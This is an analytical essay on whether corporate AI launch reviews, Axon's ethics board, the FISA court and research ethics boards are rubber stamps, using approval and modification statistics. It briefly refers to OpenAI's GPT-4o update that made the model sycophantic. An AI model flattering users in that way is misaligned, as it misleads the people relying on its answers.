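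There was also a case for launching. Some staff thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in an antitrust case that the company had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, a claim that Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* questions. The reviewers might have been too cautious about a chatbot released with warnings to a limited audience. If so, Google would have been justified in overruling them, but not in removing their recommendation from the document.

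Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The Times reported that ethicists and other employees had warned in several documents the previous year that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. These seem to have been general warnings about the technology, written long before there was a finished product to review, so they are weaker evidence that a review was overruled. In an internal email in March, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it a fatal error to "worry about things that can be fixed later". Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

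Skipping review altogether is a different failure from launching despite objections. Google may also have launched some products without review, since two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of its products were almost entirely voluntary.

### Axon's ethics board and the armed drone

Axon makes Tasers, which are electric shock weapons, and body cameras for the police. In 2022, its AI Ethics Board of 12 outside advisers voted on a proposed Taser drone. Outsiders can examine that decision in detail, which is rare for a review body, and recorded dissent is rare even on ordinary company boards.

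*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on Axon's proposal for a Taser that police could attach to drones and robots. Axon told the board about the plan in 2021. The board chose to examine only the use it found most persuasive, in which an officer facing an armed person could send a drone instead of shooting. An ordinary Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so officers in that position often use a gun.

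The members first designed the safest trial they could. A supervisor would have to approve each shot before the drone could fire, elected lawmakers would have to authorise the programme, and the public would be able to see video of each use. They then voted eight to four against Axon running the trial, even if it adopted every safeguard. Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* dates the vote to May 2022.

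The four who supported a trial in a few cities pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial. The eight who opposed it took the possible benefit seriously but did not trust the safeguards to work in practice. Police departments often fail to enforce their own policies, courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers fired by one department may find work at another.

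On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote and before receiving the board's reasons, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones anyway. A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May, and Axon now proposed to install the drones in schools, a use the board had never evaluated. The company told the board shortly before the announcement. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the members.

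Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that the board was only advisory and that Axon had rejected its advice before. They had expected that the company might run the trial despite the board's vote, but they objected to Axon rushing ahead with a much broader plan and breaking its commitment to consult them.

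The vote count supports this explanation. Only eight members had voted against testing an armed drone, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have voted for the trial and still quit after Axon bypassed the board.

Smith soon backed down. Board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving. Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022) reports that Smith then announced a pause "in light of feedback" on 5 June. In AP's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), Smith said the original announcement was meant to start a conversation. He later told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and that the delivery date he had given was not a real launch date.

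If that is true, Axon had no finished product to launch, and the case is about a company ignoring advice on what to develop. It is still useful evidence about how much an advisory vote can achieve. A year of deliberation and a two-to-one majority did not stop the announcement. The resignations seem to have stopped the project within days, but members who resign lose their influence inside the company.

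The pause was temporary. By April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as an opportunity to explore, and in July it bought a Belgian drone company. As of September it had not shipped a Taser drone. It had replaced the ethics board with an advisory council led by an Axon executive vice president, and The Markup found that the old board's public reports seemed to have disappeared from Axon's website.

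The old board had some influence over Axon. The company had followed its advice to keep facial recognition out of its products, and had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media. But the board had no way to hold Axon to its advice when the chief executive badly wanted to do something else, so those decisions alone make it look more powerful than it was.

Nine members on the losing side wrote the published history, so Axon might tell parts of it differently, but they reported the minority's reasons fairly and at some length. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has no comparable record of who favoured the launch, who opposed it and why.

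### What staff said in 2026

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he complained that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". He said OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care, and he blamed this on the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

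Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. OpenAI handled GPT-4o's sycophancy roughly this way, and the fix took only a few days. Robinson argued that the method "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear power, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay. He had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security.

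Robinson's account is valuable because he saw how test results became published reports and led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, so he was criticising a system he had helped to build. If he is right about the pace, a review without objections is less reassuring, because the reviewers may not have had time to find a reason to object.

But a company with a broken culture can still make good decisions, and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only five days before Robinson's essay appeared. Robinson's complaint is too general to show that OpenAI overrode a review. That would require evidence that someone objected to a particular launch beforehand and OpenAI decided to proceed. Someone who resigns in protest is also likely to be unhappier than the colleagues who stay.

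Silence is also hard to interpret, because employees who say nothing may be satisfied, may fear losing their jobs, or may have signed agreements not to talk. Axon's former board members had signed such agreements and could write only about plans the company had already made public.

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

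The number of sources makes it likely that the disagreement is real and fairly widespread, but it doesn't show what share of employees agree or whether any of the sources took part in a launch review. More importantly, the companies had not released these models, so nobody had yet overruled an objection to releasing them. Objections may have been keeping the models from release, but it is equally possible that the models had not reached a review or that the companies were holding them back for commercial reasons.

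OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview supports the claim that it might hold back, but no public account describes its reviewers asking for a restriction that its executives opposed.

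## What can an approval rate show?

An approval rate is the share of submissions that a review body approves, with or without conditions. A very high rate is only weak evidence that a review is a rubber stamp, because an effective review can have one too. If product teams know what the reviewers would refuse, they fix or abandon their worst proposals before submitting them, and the reviewers then approve nearly everything they see. The share of cases in which reviewers demand changes is usually more informative. AI companies have published some counts of their reviews, but rarely with the number of proposals that the reviewers refused or changed.

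### How a strict review can end up refusing nothing

Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, sets up a review body that refuses three of the first ten proposals it receives. Each refusal wastes weeks of a product team's work and causes some embarrassment. The teams read the reviewers' reasons, and within a year they are testing for the same faults themselves, asking reviewers for informal opinions, and dropping ideas that have no chance of approval. The body then approves all of the next 40 proposals, although its standards have not changed.

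Anticipatory compliance, in which teams change a release to meet reviewers' expectations before submitting it, happens only if the reviewers are predictable and teams have enough reason to avoid a refusal. If reviewers approve everything, teams submit whatever they like. A company where teams comply in advance and a company where reviewers approve everything would both report an approval rate of 100%.

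In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business for help using AI to decide whom to lend money to. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, because a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. The committee also adopted a policy of rejecting every deal related to creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on the problem, and it circulated the policy to staff. After that, salespeople had little reason to bring it such deals. A count of refusals would include this decision only once, though it may have stopped dozens of projects.

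A company can also filter proposals by publishing rules in advance. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a category of "restricted uses", which the company's Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. A team that finds its idea in this category may never submit it.

Teams may learn from reviewers how to get products approved without making them safer, such as by describing a product in a way that avoids a closer look or copying the risk section from the last proposal that passed. This raises the approval rate as effectively as real improvement does. Any company with no refusals can say that its teams know the rules, so that explanation shouldn't be given much weight unless the company can show early drafts or abandoned proposals.

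### What 40 approvals out of 40 can prove

Probability gives a rough measure of how much an approval rate should change an outsider's mind. Suppose a review body has approved 40 out of 40 submissions. A rubber stamp would certainly produce this record. A working body that refuses 2% of submissions, after teams have filtered out their worst ideas, would have about a 45% chance of producing it (0.98^40).

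The strength of the evidence is the first probability divided by the second. Here that is 1 divided by 0.45, so the record favours a rubber stamp by about 2.2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a rubber stamp at 69%.

| Share of submissions a working body would refuse | Its chance of approving 40 out of 40 | Odds in favour of a rubber stamp |
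|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 13% | 8 to 1 |
| 7.2% | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.013% | 7,500 to 1 |

Every row uses the same record and changes only the assumption about a working body. People who expect a serious review to refuse a fifth of submissions will take 40 approvals as near-certain proof of a rubber stamp, while those who expect heavy filtering before submission will hardly change their minds. The approval rate doesn't measure how much of that filtering takes place.

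The third row also shows how high the refusal rate could be. With no refusals in 40 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, or one submission in 14, at the usual 95% confidence level. A body with that rate would still have a 5% chance of refusing none of the 40. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the upper limit, in this case 7.5%.

Each additional case adds only a little evidence. An outsider would need to see about 150 approvals in a row to favour a rubber stamp by 20 to 1 over a body that refuses 2% of submissions. A developer that launched ten models a year would take 15 years to reach that number.

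### Why conditions are more telling

Reviewers can approve a proposal and still require changes, but rubber-stamp reviewers have little reason to do so. Suppose reviewers who assess proposals seriously attach conditions to 60% of their cases, while rubber-stamp reviewers attach them to 5%, perhaps to keep up appearances. An outsider examines five cases and finds conditions in three.

For the working body, the probability of three cases with conditions and two without, in a given order, is 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.035. For the rubber stamp it is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00011. The five cases therefore favour the working body by about 300 to 1. If all five came from the body that had approved 40 out of 40, the combined evidence would still favour a working body by more than 130 to 1.

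Calculating these odds requires both rates, but nobody has measured how often a rubber-stamp review attaches conditions. It could do so often, without creating extra work, by listing safeguards the product team had already planned. If it did this in 30% of cases, the odds would fall from 300 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. At 60%, the conditions would provide no evidence. The calculation is therefore worth doing only for binding conditions.

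The calculation also treats the cases as independent. If reviewers wrote one condition and copied it into the next two approvals, the three conditions should count as one, and the odds drop to about 2 to 1. Approvals can be overcounted too. If 35 of the 40 approved submissions were minor updates that no sensible reviewer would refuse, only five tested whether the body would refuse anything. The odds against a body that would refuse a fifth of such cases then fall to about 3 to 1, from 7,500 to 1.

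A review body could also examine small products strictly but approve with little scrutiny the flagship model that the chief executive has promised to investors. The share of releases on which it imposed conditions would look reasonable, even though the review had failed in the most important case.

Finally, the outsider has to see all the cases, or at least a random sample. If a company chooses which five cases to describe, finding that three had conditions proves very little.

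### A court that almost never refuses

The same argument has gone on for years about an American court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may carry out wiretaps and searches to gather foreign intelligence. Eleven federal judges take turns handling the requests, in secret, and they normally hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 agencies made 33,900 requests and the judges refused 11, an approval rate of 99.97%, according to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*

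Many critics have concluded that the court is a rubber stamp. Its defenders reply that the government often has to change a request before the judges approve it. According to an article from the Federal Bar Association (2016), this reply is unconvincing because the official figures up to 2013 showed only 533 modified requests out of more than 35,000, about 1.5%.

The official figures left out most of what the court did. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, the court's presiding judge explained its procedure to the Senate in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (Walton, 2013) and an earlier letter enclosed with it. He wrote that the government normally sends a near-final draft of an application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, telephones the government with questions, and writes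 an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the judge. The judge then forms a preliminary view, which the lawyer passes on to the government.

At that point the government can add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the request unchanged or give up. The published statistics counted only final applications, so the government usually knew what the answer would be before a request was counted.

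The court then began its own count. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted. Walton warned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call." An AI company would have the same trouble deciding whether its reviewers or its engineers first thought of a safeguard.

### Two counts of the same year

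Since 2015, the law has required court administrators to publish a separate count that starts with the government's drafts. The Department of Justice (2026) gave both counts for 2025 in one letter to Congress. The figures cover requests for electronic surveillance and physical searches.

| | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 254 | 257 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Refused in part | None reported | 15 |
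| Refused in full | None reported | 3 |

The court changed about 3% of requests by the first count, and changed or refused 100 of 257 (39%) by the second. The three proposals refused in full probably never became final applications, which would explain the difference between 257 and 254.

The second count is better because of how it defines denials and modifications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a request as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. It counts a modification only if it is substantive, such as a shorter period of surveillance, a new duty to report back or a different description of the target. Even this count misses some of the court's influence. It excludes cases in which the government only added facts to its application, and it can't include requests that government lawyers never drafted because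 they expected to lose.

Modification rates are also hard to interpret. For the kinds of request in the table, the court changed or refused about 26% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have become more careless. For an older series, EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* shows that the court modified 200 of 212 applications for business records in 2012 but only 4 of 170 in 2014. A change this large makes it hard to say what the court's normal rate is, which the calculation above requires.

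The business-records series also casts doubt on the critics' count of 533 modifications up to 2013. The court modified 560 business-records applications between 2010 and 2013 alone, so the critics must have left these out.

### What the court's approval rate means

Clarke argues that people should stop using the approval rate as evidence against the court, because government lawyers have little reason to file a request that will fail. Preparing an application takes time, and losing repeatedly in front of the same judges is embarrassing. After tens of thousands of requests, the lawyers know what the judges will accept, and when they are unsure, the court tells them.

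If this is right, other proceedings in which judges hear only one side should have similar results, and they do. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008 they approved 760 of 763 requests to search a property and tell the owner later.

Judges may be rubber-stamping those requests too, and Clarke accepts that this is a credible objection. The comparison shows that the surveillance court isn't unusual, but it can't show that any of these reviews work. Clarke is also unimpressed by the judges' defence of themselves, because even if every altered request in 2013 would otherwise have failed, the judges still approved more than three-quarters of requests unchanged.

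His strongest point is that the approval rate might stay near 100% even if Congress reformed the court in ways that fully satisfied its critics, because the government would adjust to the new standard. If so, the rate can't distinguish a good court from a bad one. This is consistent with the earlier calculation. A body that refuses 11 requests in 33,900 has a 98.7% chance of approving any 40 in a row, so a rubber stamp would be only 1.01 times as likely to produce that record.

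The modification rate is much better evidence, and it suggests that the court is not a rubber stamp. Judges have also given fairly consistent figures for it. In March 2026 James Boasberg, a former member of the court, said that about 20% of applications need changes, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. That matches the administrators' figures for 2024.

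But a court can demand changes and still approve things it shouldn't. Patel and Koreh (2021), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, note that the Justice Department conceded that at least two orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had not met the legal standard. They blame part of the court's weakness on its one-sided hearings. Since 2015 the court has had to consider appointing outside lawyers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, and many of these lawyers argue for privacy. Patel and Koreh found that the lawyers' views had visibly influenced the court in only two sets of cases.

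One of those cases shows how small a condition can be. In 2015 the outside lawyers proposed that FBI staff write down their reasons for searching certain intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court adopted the idea in 2018, after the FBI had repeatedly misused these searches. Patel and Koreh call this a step in the right direction but agree with the judges that it was only a modest procedural hurdle. In a table of outcomes, this requirement would count the same as a condition that ended the searches.

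John Bates, another former presiding judge, had opposed stronger versions of this reform, arguing that the government would tell the court less if an opponent were present. AI companies might face a similar trade-off if they let outsiders argue against a launch, since product teams could be less willing to write down their doubts.

Judges also depend on the facts the government gives them. The Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's fact-checking for 29 applications that the court had approved. The department then reported 209 errors in those applications to the court and considered four of them material, according to the inspector general's *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report on the FBI’s Execution*. Lawfare published a response arguing that most of the errors were technical and that none had affected a decision.

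Both sides may be right about the 29 applications, but the court had approved them without knowing about the errors, and nobody could have learned this from a count of refusals or modifications. Reviewers who weigh their evidence carefully aren't rubber-stamping, but they will still make bad decisions if the evidence is wrong. Reviewers of an AI model are in a similar position when the developer's own staff run the tests.

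### What AI companies have published

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme reviews AI systems that could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. In the same 12 months, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

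Microsoft reports that more than 30% of the 450 cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. Of those custom products, about 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% for financial services. In its account of release reviews, however, Microsoft does not report how many submissions reviewers refused, changed or approved as proposed. It could presumably count these results, since it can already sort cases by industry.

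There is some evidence that reviews impose conditions on releases. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Sensitive Uses reviews end in requirements that "often go beyond" the company's general rules. One example is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being added to a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. These conditions are specific and sensible, and they limit the product. But Microsoft chose the example, and "often" could mean 30% of cases or 80%.

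Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft also claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. If so, its refusal rate is above zero, but could be anything from a fraction of a percent to a substantial share.

An approval rate also leaves out products that never go through review. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company's reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models.

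A launch that bypasses a review board does not lower the board's approval rate, even though it probably reflects worse on the review than an ordinary approval does. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Microsoft's 2026 figures on release reviews do not include a count for this board.

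The best public account of refusals is still a 2021 Reuters report based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

| Review body | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Google Cloud ethics committee | AI to assess borrowers for a financial firm | Refused in October 2020 |
| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | New features that infer people's emotions | Held back from 2020 |
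| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | Released in February 2021, with checks on consent and buyers |
| IBM's AI Ethics Board | Facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings | Refused early in the COVID-19 pandemic |

At least one of these decisions went against a clear commercial interest, since Google's cloud business thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Microsoft's panel debated the voice software for more than two years, and even then required proof that the person whose voice was copied had agreed. Google's ruling on emotions also affected a service on the market since 2015, which sorted photographs of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A second cloud committee began reviewing that service in 2021.

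These cases make it unlikely that the committees were pure rubber stamps. But Reuters heard about them from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had good reason to pick impressive ones. Two of the four were customer requests, which are easier to refuse than a finished product the company has spent years building. Rights activists told Reuters that such committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits how open they can be.

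Reuters gives no totals for any of the three companies, so its examples can't give a refusal rate. The published Microsoft figures include totals but don't include the number of refusals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the figures that American law requires for the surveillance court, including the numbers of applications submitted, granted, modified and denied. An AI company could publish the same four numbers without revealing anything about an individual product. It would also need to count proposals that teams withdrew after a warning, as the court administrators do.

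Such figures would be most useful where reviewers handle many submissions, as at Microsoft. If its reviewers had refused none of 450 submissions, their true refusal rate would almost certainly be below 0.7%. Frontier developers release far fewer models. A review body that had approved all 12 of the OpenAI launches David Robinson worked on could still have a true refusal rate of up to 22%. With so few cases, the reviewers' requirements in each one matter much more than the number of approvals.

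## What do research ethics boards show about refusals and required changes?

American research ethics boards, known as institutional review boards (IRBs), rarely refuse a study, but they question or change most of the studies they discuss. They must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Researchers have recorded their meetings, and government investigators have sent them a fake study, so outsiders know much more about how IRBs behave than about how AI developers' review bodies do. The evidence supports the idea that required changes reveal more than refusals, but it also shows that a board can correct the wording of a dangerous proposal and then approve it.

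### How a board handles a study

A researcher first sends the board a protocol (the written plan of the study) and the consent form that participants will sign. In an older survey described by the National Academies, half of the boards gave each proposal to individual members for close reading, half took formal votes, and about a quarter required everyone to agree.

Federal rules require a research ethics board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and bar members from reviewing any study in which they have a conflict of interest. Before approving a study, members must be satisfied that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that the researchers will obtain participants' informed consent and protect their privacy.

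A research ethics board can approve a study as it is, approve it once the researcher has made specified changes, defer it, or refuse it. The board defers a study when the protocol leaves too much unanswered for members to say which changes would be enough, and the study then has to come back to another meeting. A clinical trial of an experimental drug or device can't legally begin until the researchers have made every change the board asked for. The board must also review the study again at least once a year.

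The minutes must show who attended, what the board did, and how many members voted for and against. No AI developer publishes that much about a launch review, but minutes can still mislead. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on judging the quality of boards, warns that a few people often dominate the discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality. A unanimous vote would not reveal this. A short discussion is also hard to interpret, because the study may have been straightforward.

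### What do boards change?

The scale of the system makes refusals hard to interpret. In *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, a study for the US National Institutes of Health, Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998) estimated that 491 institutional review boards (IRBs) carried out 284,000 reviews a year, including 105,000 first reviews of new studies. That is about 214 new studies per board, or four a week, so a board that refused one in a hundred would turn down only about two a year. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) compared IRBs with a review they had designed for AI research, and said that IRBs rarely refuse studies.

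A board with that workload might approve a study because it is good or because nobody had time to find its faults. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in 1996 that some boards spent one or two minutes on a review, according to its testimony *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009). In June 1998 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) complained that boards were reviewing too many studies too quickly. But Bell and colleagues concluded the same month that boards were giving adequate protection at a reasonable cost, according to an HHS summary.

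People involved in ethics review tend to rate it favourably in surveys. In one early study, 96 to 99% of respondents thought that review protected research subjects. Recordings of what boards say are better evidence than these surveys.

*How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) compared boards' discussions with the federal criteria for approving research. Between November 2006 and July 2009, the researchers observed and recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres, where members reviewed 104 protocols. The boards discussed informed consent in 102 of these reviews, and in 92 (88% of the total) they raised questions about consent or asked for changes to it.

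These boards clearly did not approve studies without scrutiny, but they were less thorough about risk. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, an article critical of the IRB system, notes that when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of the recorded reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Half of the reviews did not compare the risks with the benefits, although that comparison is central to whether a board may approve a study. When a protocol excluded a group of people without explaining why, the board did not discuss the exclusion 60% of the time.

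Some of these gaps may be harmless. Members may have weighed the risks while reading the papers at home, or staff may have dealt with them before the meeting. Boards also often asked researchers to change a study's design, not just its paperwork. Lidz was favourably impressed, saying in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything." However, these boards were at leading institutions and their members knew that researchers were in the room, so ordinary boards may well do worse when no one is observing them.

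Consent forms can matter a great deal. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of symptoms that included fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. Kutz reports that the drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants were told about them.

Still, consent forms probably get so much attention partly because any board member can spot and fix a confusing sentence, while few can judge whether a dose is safe. Members of a launch review could likewise spend their meetings improving the system card and never compare the model's dangers with its benefits, and the review's records would still show many required changes.

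### The undercover test of 2009

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested the IRB system with a study that no board should have approved. They invented a medical device company with fake officials and a mailbox for an address. Its product was meant to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

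The investigators had no expertise in the subject. They wrote the protocol from information on the internet, left parts of it vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. Then they sent the protocol to three independent IRBs, which are private boards outside the organisation doing the research.

| | First board | Second board | Third board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | A simpler consent form | The results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol | A diagram for recording incisions, and answers about timing and locations |
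| What it or its staff thought | "probably very safe" | "awful" and "junk" | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
| Outcome | Unanimous approval | No approval; the investigators withdrew | Unanimous rejection; the investigators withdrew |

ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast first approved it on the condition that the company rewrite its consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand it. The investigators rewrote the form using more material from the internet, and the board members then voted for the study. The members had never spoken to anyone at the company or asked to see the animal tests.

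The fake company also claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared its device for sale. Coast's minutes show that the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the agency's public database would have shown that the device had no such clearance.

Coast's condition shows why counting conditions can mislead anyone judging a review. The requirement was specific, the board checked it before approval, and the company couldn't start without meeting it, but it had nothing to do with whether the device would hurt anyone. A table of outcomes would still list the case as an approval with required changes, the same as one in which the board had made a trial safer.

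A customer would have found no warning sign in Coast's earlier record, as the GAO describes it. The board had approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies. It was named as a reviewer in more than 70 "assurances", the formal promises to follow federal ethics rules that researchers must make before receiving HHS funding. It advertised the speed of its reviews and a "triple check" for quality.

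After the test, Coast admitted it had trusted the system because of its members' professional credentials. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

### Why one fake study proved so much

The undercover test exposed Coast because the investigators had built the faults into the study themselves and so knew it should be rejected. The other two boards showed that careful readers could find those faults. Years of approvals could not have exposed Coast, because outsiders don't know how many of the approved studies should have been rejected.

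If a careful board would approve such a protocol one time in 20, an approval is 20 times as likely to come from a rubber-stamp board, which approves everything, as from a careful one. That single approval is as strong as the evidence from about 150 routine approvals in the earlier calculation. A refusal is even more informative because a rubber-stamp board would never refuse, so the third board's single refusal showed that it was not one.

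The test covered only three boards, which is too few to estimate how many others would have failed, and the investigators chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome than usual. They also lied to the boards, so Coast's worst mistake was believing a false claim it could easily have checked, which is a little different from seeing the danger and ignoring it. Even the two stricter boards didn't question the forged CV or licence.

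The second board's records may not show a refusal, because the investigators gave up after reading its questions. The board still stopped the study, but an auditor who counted only formal votes would miss this, just as the surveillance court's old statistics left out the requests that the government dropped.

The investigators also created a fake IRB, registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked to add a clinic to an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS also accepted an assurance from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer. Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and assurance applications a month and did not check whether the information was true.

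These approvals made the fraud more convincing. Staff at one of the boards that turned the study down said the assurance number on the company's website had given it credibility. A safety framework or an outside certificate could likewise make an AI developer seem credible when nobody has checked what the framework or certificate is based on.

### Do the boards protect anyone?

Other studies have found disagreement like that among the three boards. In an earlier experiment described by the National Academies, Goldman and Katz sent identical protocols to 32 boards. The 22 that took part were substantially inconsistent in how they applied ethical standards. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and also found a good deal of variation. They concluded that researchers still had much to learn about how well boards work.

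Required changes are harder to interpret when boards disagree about the same study. If one hospital's board demands a change and another approves the study without it, either the second board missed something or the first asked for something unnecessary. The first board influenced the study in both cases, but there is little evidence on whether such changes make anyone safer.

Most research on ethics review examines how the boards operate. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) found 198 papers. Of these, 147 assessed administrative processes and 103 reported the views of board members. Only seven studied research participants, whom the boards exist to protect.

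HHS inspects few of the roughly 2,300 American boards it oversees, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). One of its agencies aims for just three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every board once would take more than 500 years, though the Food and Drug Administration also carries out its own inspections. Neither agency had ever assessed how effective the boards are, according to a University of Pennsylvania account of the GAO report.

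The GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts and others together to work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. An HHS advisory committee spent much of a meeting that March on the idea, according to PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics. Officials were still discussing how to tell whether the boards worked more than forty years after the government wrote their basic principles.

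It is hard to measure whether ethics boards prevent injuries, because most studies would have injured nobody anyway. Review is also compulsory for much of the riskiest research, so there is no obvious group of unreviewed trials for comparison. The effect of AI launch reviews is even harder to measure, because the disasters they are supposed to prevent are rarer and developers release far fewer models than hospitals run studies.

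Nobody has properly tested whether IRBs keep people safe, so a company can't cite them as proof that internal review does. The boards may still prevent some harm. Two of the three would have stopped the fake device, and a real device like it might have caused serious infections.

### Stanford's review of AI research

Most AI research never reaches an IRB because it doesn't legally involve human subjects. Under federal rules, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Stanford University therefore set up an Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to examine those effects in AI research proposals.

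The university's main AI institute sends the panel only the proposals it already wants to fund, and releases the money only after the review. Researchers write a short statement of the harm their work could do to society and how they will reduce it. At least two academics from different fields read the statement and rate their concern from one to five. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which researchers must reply before it will recommend funding. The panel can recommend against a project, but the institute makes the final decision, much as OpenAI's leadership does when its Safety Advisory Group advises it.

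In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 (39%) back to the researchers. These were all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects. Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, say this was because each had an appropriate plan for reducing its risks.

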